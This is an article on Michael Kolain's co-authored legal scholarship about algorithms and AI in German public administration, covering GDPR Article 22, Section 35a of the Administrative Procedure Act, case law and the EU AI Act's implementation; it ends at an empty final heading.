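# Michael Kolain on robot law and AI in German public administration

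## Who is Michael Kolain, and which legal rules does the work start from?

Michael Kolain is a German legal scholar who works on the law of new technologies, especially algorithms and artificial intelligence in public administration. Kolain did most of this work at the German Research Institute for Public Administration (FÖV) in Speyer, in a team under the law professor Mario Martini. It covers decisions that authorities hand over to software, the supervision of AI systems and robots, and the data these systems use. Nearly all of it is co-authored and builds on a few rules of European data protection law and German administrative law.

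### Career

Kolain joined the FÖV's digitalisation unit as a researcher when it began, according to the author notes in *Automatisch erlaubt?* ("Automatically permitted?"), a 2020 study by Martini, Botta and colleagues for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a private German foundation. Martini had led the unit since 2016, and Kolain was one of its coordinators by January 2020. Kolain's earlier activities included a visiting stay at the Korea Legislation Research Institute in 2018 and a seminar at the Catholic University of Lyon in 2019. According to the notes, Kolain also worked intensively on *Blackbox Algorithmus*, Martini's 2019 book on how the law should supervise algorithmic systems.

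Kolain also specialised in the blockchain, a shared register that many computers keep synchronised and that is hard to alter afterwards. This matters to data protection lawyers because people have a right to have their personal data erased in many circumstances. Kolain sat on the expert panel of the European Blockchain Observatory and Forum and represented consumer interests in blockchain standardisation at the German, European and international standards bodies. The Robotics and AI Law Society's undated profile *Michael Kolain* lists both posts, along with work as an independent expert for iRights.Lab, a Berlin think tank. The society (RAILS) is an association concerned with the law of robots and AI, and Kolain sits on its executive board.

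In October 2022 Kolain began advising on digital policy in the German parliament. Kolain's latest recorded affiliation is with the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie (Centre for Digital Rights and Democracy). Markus Beckedahl, a co-founder of the re:publica conference, started this non-profit company in 2025, according to the author note in his *Jenseits der Plattformlogik*. On 2 November 2026 the centre published a comment by Jasmin Ehbauer and Kolain, and the byline links to the centre's own team pages, so Kolain was on the team by then. The byline gives no job title, and the RAILS profile still lists the parliamentary job in the present tense, so it is unclear whether the position at the centre replaced that job or the two overlap.

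The Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's comment *KI als Gesellschaftspolitik* (2026) replies to a speech by Chancellor Friedrich Merz at the government's Digital Summit. Merz had called AI a matter of social policy, with people at the centre. Ehbauer and Kolain welcome this statement but doubt the policy behind it. Civil society was barely represented at the summit, they write, the previous summit's measures were mainly economic, and in Brussels the government leans towards deregulation. They also see a contradiction in the government's plan to rely on foreign AI models until German ones are ready, because governments have done this for decades while dependence on US firms kept growing. The comment is political and contains no legal analysis, so it shows where Kolain stands politically in 2026 but little about how they would now interpret a statute.

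### The main texts and who signed them

Martini's name is on much of this literature, sometimes with Kolain's and sometimes without. The texts that matter most are these:

- *Privacy by BlockChain Design* (2018), by Christian Wirth and Kolain, on handling personal data with a blockchain in a way that complies with European law.
- *Blackbox Algorithmus* (2019), by Martini alone, with Kolain as a contributor.
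- *Automatisch erlaubt?* (2020), by Martini, Jonas Botta, David Nink and Kolain, on whether five uses of algorithms would be lawful in Germany.
- *Datenhoheit* (2021), by Martini, Kolain and colleagues, on a German policy term that means "authority over data".
- *Anonymity Assessment* (a 2021 manuscript, printed in 2022), by Kolain, Christian Grafenauer and Martin Ebers, on a tool for measuring how anonymous a data set is.
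- *KI als Gesellschaftspolitik* (2026), by Ehbauer and Kolain.

Kolain is not the sole author of any of the six works. He shares the title page of the 2020 study, but its chapter on university admissions lists only Martini and Botta as authors. The proposals in *Blackbox Algorithmus* are Martini's, though Kolain helped with the book.

### Personal and anonymous data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018. It binds companies and public authorities alike, and it takes precedence over national law. Martini and colleagues stress the consequence for Germany: because the regulation aims to harmonise the handling of personal data almost completely, the member states have little freedom left to regulate algorithmic systems by themselves. (Police and prosecutors, when they investigate or prevent crime, come under a separate EU directive of 2016.)

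The first question is whether the data are personal. Article 4 of the GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. A name identifies someone directly. An identity number, a location trace or an online identifier can do so indirectly, and so can a combination of harmless facts. "Dentist, aged 61, lives in this village" contains no name, but it is personal data if the village has only one dentist.

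Anonymous data are data from which nobody can be identified, and the GDPR does not apply to them. Under its recital 26 (one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles), whether someone can be identified depends on the means that the holder of the data or another person is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, the time and the technology available. Data can therefore be anonymous even if identification is possible in theory. Because the test is one of likelihood, there will be hard cases near the line. The answer can also change with time, because a data set that was safe against the computers and public records of 2018 may not be safe against those of 2026.

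Pseudonymised data lie between the two. A code replaces the name, and somebody keeps the key separately. Anyone who can access the key still holds personal data. The European Commission has proposed taking part of this category out of the GDPR, which Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, has sharply criticised.

The classification determines whether the whole body of rules applies. For example, the burglary forecasts that German police forces used around 2020 drew on aggregated, anonymised data about areas, so Martini and colleagues placed them outside data protection law in principle.

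### A legal basis and a fixed purpose

Processing personal data requires a legal basis. Article 6 of the GDPR lists six: consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, the protection of someone's vital interests, a task in the public interest, and legitimate interests that outweigh those of the person concerned. Public authorities cannot rely on legitimate interests for their official tasks. In practice they mostly use a legal obligation or a public task, both of which must be based in EU or national law. An authority that wants to process its files with a new program therefore has to find a statute that covers that use.

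Article 5 also requires anyone who collects personal data to do so for a specified purpose and not to use the data in a way incompatible with that purpose. This is a serious constraint on machine learning, which benefits from combining old data for new purposes. A university has good reasons to hold its students' grades, course choices and login records, but those reasons do not automatically allow it to merge all these data to predict who will drop out. In their summary, Martini and colleagues treat the purpose requirement as a main obstacle to the course-advice programs that some American universities use.

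### Article 22 GDPR: fully automated decisions

In addition to the rules on legal basis and purpose, which govern the processing of data, Article 22 governs the decisions that result from it. It gives every person the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if that decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The refusal of a benefit has a legal effect, and the recitals give the automatic rejection of an online credit application as an example of a similarly significant effect. A film recommendation has neither kind of effect, so Article 22 does not cover it.

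The rule's scope depends mostly on the word "solely". Europe's data protection authorities say in their joint guidelines that human involvement must be meaningful, which means that the person must have the authority and competence to change the outcome. If any human involvement were enough, a public authority could escape the rule by having a clerk press a button.

Three exceptions exist. A fully automated decision is lawful where

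- it is necessary for concluding or performing a contract with the person,
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards, or
- the person has given explicit consent.

The safeguards differ between the exceptions. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can demand human intervention, state their view and contest the decision. Where a statute authorises the automation, Article 22 leaves it to the legislature to write suitable safeguards into that statute, and does not specify them. Such decisions may use sensitive data, such as data on health or religion, only with explicit consent or on the basis of a law that serves a substantial public interest, again with safeguards. Separate articles require whoever makes such decisions to give the person meaningful information about the logic involved.

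For a public authority, the statutory exception matters most. Tax assessments, for example, are not usually based on a contract with the citizen, and according to the recitals, consent is unlikely to be free where one side is as powerful as the state. Martini and colleagues therefore conclude that the German legislature must create an express legal basis before software can allocate university places without human involvement.

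Lawyers long disagreed about whether Article 22 is a right that a person has to invoke or a prohibition that applies by itself. Its wording ("shall have the right") favours the first view. Martini and Botta took the second view in their chapter, and so did the EU's Court of Justice in December 2023, in a case about credit scores from the German agency SCHUFA. If Article 22 is a prohibition, an unauthorised automated decision is unlawful even if the person affected never learns that a machine made it.

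### Section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act

German law also has its own rule for the state, Section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act (*Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*), which came into force on 1 January 2017. An administrative act is the standard form in which a German authority settles an individual case, such as a permit, a refusal or an order to pay. As enacted, Section 35a lets an authority issue such an act entirely by automatic means if a legal provision allows it and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment.

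Discretion (*Ermessen*) means that the law lets the authority choose whether or how to act, usually by using the word "may". A margin of assessment (*Beurteilungsspielraum*) applies at the earlier step of judging whether the facts meet a legal term, and it means that the courts largely accept the authority's judgement. The textbook example is marking a state examination. Where neither exists, the decision is bound, which means the authority must grant the application if the requirements are met and refuse it otherwise.

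Registering a car meets the conditions of section 35a. The owner applies online, and a program checks the vehicle's data, the proof of insurance and the payment details. If everything is in order, the owner is entitled to the registration, and the authority has no discretion. Section 6g of the Road Traffic Act provides the permission that section 35a requires.

Section 35a does not let a program order the demolition of a house built without a permit, even though it could find within a second that the permit is missing from the file. Under the building codes of the German states, the authority may order demolition but does not have to. An official must therefore consider whether the owner could still obtain a permit, whether removing part of the building would be enough, and how the order would affect the people who live there.

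Discretion exists for untypical cases, which an official has to be able to notice. That answers the objection that this line is too crude because authorities often limit their discretion with internal guidelines for typical cases, which software could follow at least as consistently as a tired official. The Act makes a similar allowance even for bound decisions, where an authority that uses automatic means must take account of relevant facts that the person has put forward and that the automated procedure would miss.

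The second condition, the bar on discretion, also has limited force because Section 35a is an ordinary statute, and parliament can depart from it in a more specific one. The corresponding clauses for tax assessments and social benefits do not mention discretion and permit full automation as long as nothing in the individual case calls for an official. The bar therefore restrains authorities, and ministries or towns that make rules below the rank of a statute, far more than it restrains parliament. By contrast, no German statute can set aside Article 22.

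The two rules partly overlap. Article 22 protects living people against significant automated decisions, whoever makes them, but allows a machine to exercise discretion if a law with proper safeguards authorises it. Section 35a applies only to the state, but covers every administrative act, including trivial ones and those addressed to companies. An authority that wants to automate a decision about a citizen will usually have to satisfy both.

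As worded, both also apply only to full automation. If a program recommends a refusal and an official signs it, the program counts as decision support. The danger then is automation bias, where the official follows the recommendation without checking it. In 2020, Martini and colleagues called the GDPR's treatment of this area a regulatory gap and urged the EU to close it soon. The SCHUFA judgment has since closed part of it, because the Court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the recipient draws strongly on it. How strongly an official must rely on a recommendation before Article 22 applies still has to be judged case by case.

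## Which uses of algorithms did Kolain and co-authors find lawful in Germany?

In *Automatisch erlaubt?*, Martini and colleagues concluded that algorithms could lawfully help with most of the tasks they examined, but that Germany could not simply copy the foreign systems they took as models. They examined five uses: allocating university places, advising students, forecasting crime, supporting criminal judges and analysing social networks for commercial offers. For each, they described existing systems, mostly abroad, and asked whether the German constitution, German statutes and EU data protection law would permit them as of January 2020. Their conclusions are legal opinions about systems that mostly did not exist in Germany.

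Martini and Botta wrote the two chapters on universities, Martini and Nink wrote those on the police and the courts, and Martini and Kolain wrote the one on social networks. Only the conclusion about social networks can therefore be attributed directly to Kolain.

### University admission

France has used the Parcoursup program to distribute university places since the 2018/19 academic year. Its predecessor took account of where applicants lived, which favoured pupils from wealthy central Paris over those from the suburbs, and it took a long lawsuit to reveal the full extent of this. German admissions already partly use the same algorithm, Gale–Shapley, which matches applicants and universities according to how each ranks the other. Martini and Botta therefore focus more on what software may base the allocation on than on whether it may allocate places at all.

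Kolain and his co-authors start from the constitution. Nobody has a right to a particular university place, but freedom of occupation and equality before the law entitle German applicants to a share in the existing places under appropriate and reasonable criteria. Parliament has to set these criteria, because German constitutional law requires it to take all essential decisions itself. Universities have some leeway but no "right to invent criteria", and neither do software companies. This removes one of the main attractions of machine learning. A program could search LinkedIn or Facebook data for traits that predict success in a medical degree, but a university could not select by those traits unless a statute provided for them.

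Parliament's own choice is limited too. Quotas for local applicants conflict with the constitutional rule that every German has the same civic rights in every state. Selecting applicants by their finances would also be unlawful, because money has no relevant connection with access to education. This would be so even if poorer students drop out more often because they have to work.

Next, Article 22 of the GDPR requires a statute for full automation. Martini and Botta add that applicants must then be able to present their case and have a human check the result. This safeguard is sensible, but its legal basis is weaker than they suggest, because they rely partly on a paragraph that covers only contract and consent.

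The last step is a system that learns its own criteria from data. Such a system might mark down applicants from districts with higher dropout rates, or use their parents' wealth in the same way, although nobody told it to consider these factors. Martini and Botta think the state would have to test the whole system regularly with artificial data sets, because spot checks by the admissions office would not be enough. In their view, only programs with fixed rules may allocate places until learning systems can effectively exclude hidden discrimination.

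This is a very high standard, and human selectors might not meet it either. Martini and Botta mention the more than 25 million dollars in bribes that bought places at elite American universities, and they count freedom from corruption among the advantages of software. They are stricter with machines mainly for a democratic reason. Parliament sets the criteria, so the state must be able to ensure that the system applies only those. But lawful criteria can indirectly bring in hidden ones. School grades, for example, tend to reflect parents' circumstances, and the chapter gives no threshold at which such a correlation becomes indirect discrimination.

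For the wider doctrine of fully automated administrative procedure, which is Martini and Nink's rather than Kolain's, the study refers to articles the two published in 2017 and 2018 and to Martini's commentary on Article 22. Martini and Nink argued there that forcing every case into a ready-made grid cannot do justice to the individual. They also read the right to human intervention narrowly, holding that a person needs particular reasons to invoke it.

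### Student advice, policing and criminal courts

The model for student advice is eAdvisor, a program at Arizona State University that recommends courses based on a student's record and the experience of former students. If a student falls behind and ignores the advice, the program temporarily blocks further course choices. Martini and Botta considered advice software lawful in most German states, but not in the form eAdvisor takes. Berlin and Brandenburg reserve subject advice to professors, and elsewhere a university would need a legal basis for the data it uses. Without consent or a special statute, it could not use files from the student aid office or the halls of residence. An automatic block on course choices would also fall under Article 22.

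Consent could solve some of these problems, but only if students could refuse without bad consequences. It would not be valid, for example, if a university required it for course registration. But if students were free to refuse, the university would lose some of the data that make the program useful.

In policing, whether a forecast is lawful depends on whether it concerns places or people. German police forces used burglary forecasts based on the finding that one professional break-in makes another nearby more likely. Martini and Nink found these area forecasts lawful, but a forecast for a very small plot could point to the residents of a single house and so become personal data. Even with a forecast, an officer needs concrete grounds in the individual case to stop someone.

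Chicago's police gave almost 400,000 people a daily score from 1 to 500 for their risk of committing or suffering violence. Martini and Nink argued that such a list would be unlawful in Germany. They thought scoring individuals might be lawful only for serious crimes and only if a statute specifically allowed it, which the state police laws did not yet do.

Their argument depends partly on whether the method works, because processing personal data is unnecessary, and therefore unlawful, if the data contribute nothing to preventing crime. They had only weak evidence that it works, as the 1,400 people with the highest scores in Chicago were involved in fewer than 20 per cent of the city's gun crimes in 2016. Better forecasts would weaken this objection, but not their objection to profiling people who have given the police no reason to do so.

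For the criminal courts, Martini and Nink examined COMPAS, an American program that rates a defendant's risk of reoffending from 1 to 10. Judges use the score when deciding on pre-trial detention, sentence length and early release. Martini and Nink ruled out replacing judges with machines because the constitution entrusts judgment to independent human beings. Software that only supports a judge is permissible in principle, but COMPAS would not be. Its questionnaire asks whether a defendant's parents have criminal records or are divorced, but a German sentence must reflect the defendant's own guilt. The manufacturer also keeps the weighting of the factors secret, so neither judge nor defendant can examine it.

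They saw more room for software in judging whether a suspect is likely to flee than in deciding the length of a sentence. Flight risk is a forecast about facts, and a program could help make such forecasts more consistent. The right length of a sentence depends partly on the purpose of punishment, which German law leaves open, so a program would have to adopt someone's view of that purpose.

### Decision support after the SCHUFA judgment

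In four of the five cases, much depends on whether a human really decides. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, can prevent that. Researchers know it mainly from medicine and aviation, but Martini and Nink also cite a study that found it in work on legal cases. They describe a related temptation to shift responsibility to the machine. In Idaho, the health department's new software halved payments for severely ill people. The department attributed the cuts to the program and called it a trade secret. Court proceedings revealed a simple spreadsheet error only years later.

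Telling judges to be critical will not remove the problem, because a program saves them time only if they rely on it to some extent. Martini and Nink therefore proposed requirements for both the program and the judge. The program should show how certain its result is and point out gaps in its data. In sensitive cases, the judge should have to give reasons for following the recommendation and say which circumstances the program may have missed. This cleverly reverses the usual expectation that people justify themselves when they depart from a computer's advice. Giving these reasons would take time, however, and judges could come to use stock phrases.

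The GDPR contained no comparable rules for decision support. Martini and Botta pointed out that a university could avoid Article 22 by designing its advice program as an assistant and leaving the final decision to a human adviser. The university would then also have no duty to explain the program's logic.

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) narrowed this loophole in its SCHUFA judgment, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). According to Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, a consumer was refused credit because of a SCHUFA score and wanted to know how the agency had calculated it. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that any harm came from the independent decision of whoever used it. The Court rejected this defence for cases where lenders draw strongly on the score, as the National Law Review's *CJEU rules GDPR prohibition automated decision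 making applies credit scoring* reports.

Two features of the case affect how widely it applies. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the Court relied on the German court's account of how strongly lenders follow the scores in practice, so it looked at lenders' behaviour rather than their formal power to decide otherwise. Matheson's *CJEU delivers important decision on automated decision making under the GDPR* explains that the Court also wanted to avoid a gap in protection. If the bank alone made the decision, the agency would not have to explain the score, and the bank generally could not, because it lacks the information.

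So Martini and colleagues were right that the wording left a gap, but wrong if they thought only new legislation could narrow it. Their advice to universities now looks risky. If advisers block nearly every student the program flags, a court could treat the flag as the decision. This is not certain, because a university that runs its own software has no outside supplier and could explain the program, which weakens the argument from the gap in protection. But the argument from actual behaviour applies just as well.

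The judgment also affects statutes that permit full automation, such as the one Martini and Botta considered necessary for university admission. Thomas Helbing notes that it limits what member states can do under this exception, and that a national law may not settle in advance a balancing of interests that the GDPR reserves for the individual case. The second point matters more to private companies than to universities because companies depend heavily on that balancing, which is also central to the chapter Kolain signed.

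### Companies and social networks

Martini and Kolain begin with Cambridge Analytica, the British firm that obtained Facebook data for political campaigns. About 270,000 people took a personality test in an app, and because the app also collected information about their friends, it gained access to the data of 87 million people. Banks and insurers are also interested in such data. The Hamburg start-up Kreditech used data from social networks and mobile phones to judge whether borrowers were creditworthy. Martini and Kolain ask when a company may use such data to tailor an offer to an individual.

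A company can get the data from the platform or look for them itself. If the platform hands them over, it needs a legal basis, and its contract with the user does not provide one. Martini and Kolain describe that contract as an exchange of services for data, in which the user pays no money and the platform uses the data to target advertising. The GDPR allows processing that is necessary to perform a contract, but what is necessary depends only on what the platform owes the user, which is to carry messages and show news from friends and other sources of interest. Its promises to advertisers or banks are irrelevant. Passing data to outsiders is not part of the service, and the platform even has a duty to protect the data from them.

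This can be avoided if the contract itself promises services from third parties, such as job offers, or if the user consents. Consent must be informed, and a clause in the small print is not enough. Someone who posts a message on a platform does not, by doing so, agree to let the platform's business partners analyse it.

The EU Court took a similar but stricter view in July 2023, in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt*, a dispute between Facebook's owner and the German competition authority. It held that a company can rely on the contract only for processing that is objectively indispensable to the service the user is meant to receive. The ruling supports Martini and Kolain's view on passing data to third parties. It also casts doubt on their more permissive starting point that targeted advertising is part of the contract, because the Court did not accept that offering a free service entitles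 a platform to personalise advertising without the user's consent.

A company that searches the network itself has no contract with the platform's users, so it will usually invoke its legitimate interests. It must pursue a legitimate interest, which can be purely commercial, and need the data for that purpose, and the interests of the person concerned must not outweigh its own. If the interests are equal, Martini and Kolain consider the processing lawful, because the GDPR forbids it only where the person's interests override the company's. Otherwise the result depends on how sensitive the data are, how much protection the person deserves, where the information came from and how closely the new purpose relates to that source.

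Martini and Kolain argue that companies may analyse what people post publicly. Article 9 of the GDPR generally forbids the use of sensitive data, for example about health or religion, but lifts the ban for data that the person has "manifestly made public". If a company may analyse even published health data, they reason, it may certainly analyse published holiday preferences. They treat a post as public if anyone can in fact retrieve it without hindrance, even if its author did not have the whole world in mind as readers. When a tourist complains in a public Facebook post that the hotel's Turkish bath was closed, anybody may draw conclusions about that person's tastes. An insurer that uses such a post must generally tell the customer where the information came from.

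Martini and Kolain concede in a footnote that even when the ban on using sensitive data is lifted, the company still needs a separate legal basis. If that basis is the balancing of interests, the outcome should not be settled in advance, even for public posts. Their argument is therefore weak where they conclude that people who publish their own data can generally claim no overriding interest in protecting it.

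They do set several limits, most of which they illustrate with banks and insurers:

- **Posts by other people.** A volunteer at a food bank publishes a selfie that also shows people collecting food. A bank may not simply use it to judge the creditworthiness of a customer in the picture, because the customer did not publish it. The same goes for nude photos that a former partner uploads in revenge.
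- **Restricted audiences.** Somebody shares paragliding pictures only with friends on the network. An accident insurer that gets hold of them may not raise the premium for dangerous sports.
- **False identities.** A clerk at a home contents insurer joins a closed Facebook group of barbecue fans under a pseudonym and learns that a customer holds wild barbecues on the balcony. The insurer may not cancel a planned premium cut for that reason.

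In a 2008 ruling on online searches by the state, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that internet users cannot rely on the identity of the people they communicate with, since they have no means of checking it. Martini and Kolain find this unconvincing for private conversations. They argue that someone who chats with one other person on Facebook or Tinder consents to talk to that person, not to whoever may be operating the profile. If a network admits only real people under their real names, a company that gets in by deception has no "legitimate" interest in what it finds there.

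Some posts are visible to every member of a network but not to outsiders. Under the Constitutional Court's reasoning, these posts would have little protection because anyone can register. Martini and Kolain nevertheless generally give the user's privacy greater weight when a post is visible only after logging in. That fits how people use these networks, but it makes the outcome depend on a login that anyone can get in a minute.

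The *Meta* judgment also tightened the exception for sensitive data that users have manifestly made public. Visiting a website about an illness does not make the visit public, even if the platform can track it. Entering information or clicking a "like" button makes the data manifestly public only if the user has clearly chosen beforehand, with full knowledge of the facts, to make them accessible to an unlimited number of people. Martini and Kolain had asked only whether everyone could retrieve the post, so a public default setting that the user never noticed could have been enough.

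The judgment concerned a platform's use of sensitive data, not an insurer reading holiday posts. But the argument from the greater to the lesser can justify only what its underlying rule allows, and that rule now requires a deliberate choice to make the data public. A customer who knowingly sets a post about depression to "public" still meets that requirement, but a disability insurer could not use the exception to analyse a post if the customer wrote it without realising that strangers could read it.

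## How should the law supervise AI systems and robots?

A system that is lawful on paper can still make mistakes in operation, and someone has to notice them. The Speyer group's most detailed proposal for this is in Martini (2017), *Algorithmen als Herausforderung für die Rechtsordnung* ("Algorithms as a challenge to the legal order"), where Kolain appears only in the acknowledgements. Martini thanks Kolain and Jan Mysegades ahead of two other colleagues for their help with the content, but does not say which ideas came from Kolain. The article presents interim results of a project on algorithms in the internet of things, which the federal justice ministry funded and which fed into *Blackbox Algorithmus*.

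Kolain has contributed little on robots. The RAILS profile, *Michael Kolain*, lists robotics among their interests, but only one of their main texts, *Anonymity Assessment*, deals specifically with robots. It covers the data that robots record, not safety or liability, so readers have to turn to other authors for those subjects.

### Why robots are difficult for the law

Ordinary software processes data and makes decisions inside a computer system, whereas a robot, as Martini notes, acts physically on the world. A robot that lifts nursing home residents out of bed, for example, needs cameras and other sensors to find the resident and avoid the furniture, and these also record visitors and staff. The GDPR applies as long as anyone in the recordings is identifiable. To address this, Kolain, Grafenauer and Ebers offer a method for measuring how anonymous such data are.

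The robot's behaviour is harder to deal with. Gruber writes in *Gefährdungshaftung für informationstechnologische Risiken* ("Strict liability for risks from information technology") that a maker can hardly foresee everything an autonomous machine will do in unpredictable surroundings. Machine learning adds to the problem. A learning system adapts its model to the data instead of following a fixed list of instructions, so Martini argues that an inspector cannot track down its errors in the traditional way. He proposes checking what the system does, both before and throughout its use.

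If the robot drops a resident, the maker, the nursing home and the carer at the controls may all have contributed. Gruber compares this with the early railways. Injured people could claim damages only from someone who was at fault, and often nobody was, so passengers and workers bore the cost while the operators profited. From 1871, German legislators responded by making operators strictly liable, which meant they had to pay regardless of fault. In return, the legislators limited liability to certain kinds of harm and to maximum sums, which made it easier to insure. Gruber thinks this approach could in principle work for robots too.

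Road traffic law already follows it for self-driving cars. The German parliament's research service explains that the keeper of a car is strictly liable and the driver is liable for fault (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Bundestages, 2026). At a higher level of automation, a human "technical supervisor" joins them, and more of the liability shifts to the manufacturer. Germany has no comparable statute for care robots, so an injured resident has to rely on the general rules on contracts, negligence and defective products.

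### Martini's controls before, during and after use

In *Blackbox Algorithmus*, Martini (2019) arranges regulatory measures by when they apply. Martini (2019) turns them into concrete proposals in *Grundlinien eines Kontrollsystems für algorithmenbasierte Entscheidungsprozesse*, a report for the federation of German consumer organisations, and thanks Kolain among six helpers. The underlying principle is risk-based regulation, meaning that duties should rise with the danger. Martini writes that software is too varied for uniform rules, although they would be easy to enact.

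The first duty applies before the system enters the market. Article 35 of the GDPR already requires an impact assessment for risky data processing, but on Martini's reading it only has to cover the consequences for data protection. The nursing home would have to consider the camera recordings but could leave out the danger of a fall. Martini wants the assessment to include physical safety and property too. The results would go into a public register, except where this would reveal legitimate secrets, much as already happens with the risk analyses behind drug approvals.

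Martini rejects state approval as a general requirement because it would burden companies with paperwork and delay useful products. He considers it appropriate for three groups of systems: those that public authorities use to allocate benefits or university places, those that could seriously harm people's fundamental rights, and those that could affect elections or public debate. He gives care robots as an example of the second group because they can injure people. Some software in this group already needs approval under medical device law.

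If the robot also decides which resident to help first, Martini would require a statistically valid link between the data it uses and the need it is meant to predict, and the law would have to permit each criterion. Even a statistically valid criterion can discriminate indirectly. For example, software that rates employees higher for working long hours will tend to give women lower ratings, because they more often work part-time to care for their families.

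The operator's duties continue while the robot is in use. Martini borrows this idea from pollution control law, where a factory's operator has obligations for as long as the plant runs. The nursing home would have to keep checking the robot's results, run a risk management system and name a responsible person. The authorities would have access to test the robot and could demand logs. They could also use control algorithms, programs that search another program's results for suspicious patterns. Supervision during use matters most for learning systems, because a test before delivery covers only the version that existed at the time.

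The last stage comes after harm has occurred. A resident who has fallen usually has to prove that something was wrong with the robot, although the home and the maker hold the data. Martini therefore discusses the burden of proof and strict liability, along with lawsuits by consumer associations and arbitration. He also wants operators to explain individual decisions when the stakes are high. Private parties do not normally have to give reasons, but he thinks this duty is justified because algorithms find correlations, not causes, and make errors that a human would not.

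Martini stops short of a right to reasonable inferences, which the Oxford researchers Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt had proposed. It would let people contest conclusions that a system draws about them, for example that a customer who moves the mouse slowly is dissatisfied. Martini objects that nobody has a right to be seen in a particular way, and that an authority can judge the assumptions behind a model better than an individual can. This is plausible for statistical methods, but the customer may know that the computer was slow, which the authority will discover only if it has time to investigate.

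### What the AI Act adopts and what it leaves out

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, contains much of what Martini proposed. This does not prove he influenced it, since product safety and environmental law had long used risk-based rules. Kolain's main texts contain no legal analysis of the Act. All predate it except the political comment with Ehbauer.

The Act bans a few practices, such as certain forms of social scoring, and sets strict duties for high-risk systems. Hiring software is high-risk, for example, and Kilian (2024) explained to the Bundestag's digital committee that companies may use it only with risk and quality management and human oversight. Below the high-risk class, some systems, such as chatbots, must disclose that they are AI, and most others face few obligations. Humanistische Union's *Künstliche Intelligenz menschenrechtlich einhegen* ("Containing AI through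 human rights") supports this tiered approach but agrees with critics that the tiers do not reflect the risks to fundamental rights consistently enough.

The Act lists software that assesses whether someone is entitled to public benefits as high-risk. The care robot is not listed, so it counts as high-risk only if EU product law, such as the rules on medical devices, requires an outside body to inspect it. Other rules apply to the robot whether or not it is high-risk. *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework* (Mahler, 2024) describes how the EU's new Machinery Regulation deals with autonomous robots, behaviour that changes through learning, and contact between robots and people.

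Because the two systems enter the high-risk class by different routes, an independent body examines the care robot before it reaches the market, while the maker of the benefits software generally certifies its own compliance. Martini wanted prior approval for both, so for software that decides about people's livelihoods, the Act is weaker than his model. A public authority must at least assess the effects on fundamental rights before it first uses such software, and a summary goes into an EU database. Sombetzki (2025), writing for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch in *Die nationale Durchführung der europäischen KI-Verordnung* ("National implementation of the European AI Act"), considers the information in the database too limited. Sombetzki asks for a compulsory register of the AI that German federal authorities use, which comes close to Martini's idea.

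The Act and the model largely agree on how to supervise systems during use. High-risk systems must keep logs, their makers must monitor them after sale, and trained people must be able to override or stop them. Under the Act, these people must also watch for automation bias. The duties apply even if an official makes the final decision, so the Act covers much of the decision support that Article 22 of the GDPR does not. The Act exempts some purely preparatory tools, but not those that profile people.

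Someone who receives a significant decision based on a listed high-risk system can ask for an explanation and complain to the supervisory authority. Other laws govern compensation. The Commission withdrew its proposal for a separate AI liability directive in 2025, but the reformed Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and lets courts presume a defect where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and a defect is at least likely. This helps the resident who has fallen, but the directive does not cover purely financial loss, such as the loss of a benefit wrongly denied by software.

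Most of the high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due in August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for AI in regulated products. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that came into force in July 2026, moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (National Law Review, 2026). Amnesty International (2026) and other rights groups had urged the EU's legislators to reject it, arguing that it would weaken the Act. The delay lets an authority use the benefits software for another sixteen months without the Act's rules on logs and oversight, although the GDPR and German administrative law still apply.

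### Who supervises AI in Germany

Martini discusses whether a single authority should supervise all algorithms and considers a support unit that would help the existing authorities. The bill that the German cabinet adopted on 10 February 2026 combines the two ideas. According to *Policy Prompt AI Act* (2026), a summary by the industry association KI Bundesverband, the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), which regulates telecommunications and energy networks, becomes the central authority. Sector regulators remain responsible for their own fields, so the financial regulator BaFin supervises AI in finance. A new coordination centre at the Federal Network Agency advises companies, especially small ones. Sixteen state authorities remain responsible for education and social affairs, and one of them could supervise the benefits software.

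The law professor Philipp Hacker, in Science Media Center's *KI-Regulierung und deutsche Umsetzung des AI Act*, welcomes the attempt to give companies a single point of contact. The dispute is mainly about AI in policing, migration and the courts. Hacker reads the AI Act as assigning these sensitive areas to the data protection authorities, whereas the German plan gives them to a new independent chamber at the Federal Network Agency. KI Bundesverband's *Referentenentwurf Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026) supports the chamber in principle. In its draft, the ministry argued that data protection authorities lack experience with product regulation. That argument is fair for robots and medical devices but weak for these areas, where the main danger is to the rights of people dealing with the state.

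### The burden on companies and authorities

Kilian (2026) told the Bundestag that many young AI companies have no legal department, and that the details of the German law may determine whether the Act slows their innovation. Martini answers this kind of objection by limiting the duties. He describes his proposals as a kit from which legislators should take only what a given danger requires, and asks them to spare small companies and charities unnecessary paperwork. Possible thresholds include staff numbers and turnover, but he also considers how many people a system affects, how serious the harm could be and whether people can avoid the system. These additional criteria are necessary because a very small company can write software used to judge a great many people.

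They also show that the objection that strict rules hold back innovation is weakest when the state itself uses AI. A start-up may lose customers to a foreign competitor while it completes the required paperwork, but a welfare office has no competitors, and an applicant who distrusts its software cannot go to another office.

The worry about overtaxed authorities is harder to answer. Martini relies on them heavily because he prefers official checks to a right of individuals to contest inferences. To keep the task manageable, he suggests that control algorithms could do some of the searching, and he would leave general social and economic effects out of the operators' checks to avoid overloading them. But none of this works without an authority that is ready to act. EU countries had to set up their supervision by 2 August 2025. In March 2026, Sombetzki (2026) told the Bundestag that Germany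 still had no such structure, so nobody could effectively enforce the Act's bans, which had applied for more than a year, or take citizens' complaints about violations.

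## How can anonymity be measured, and who should control data?

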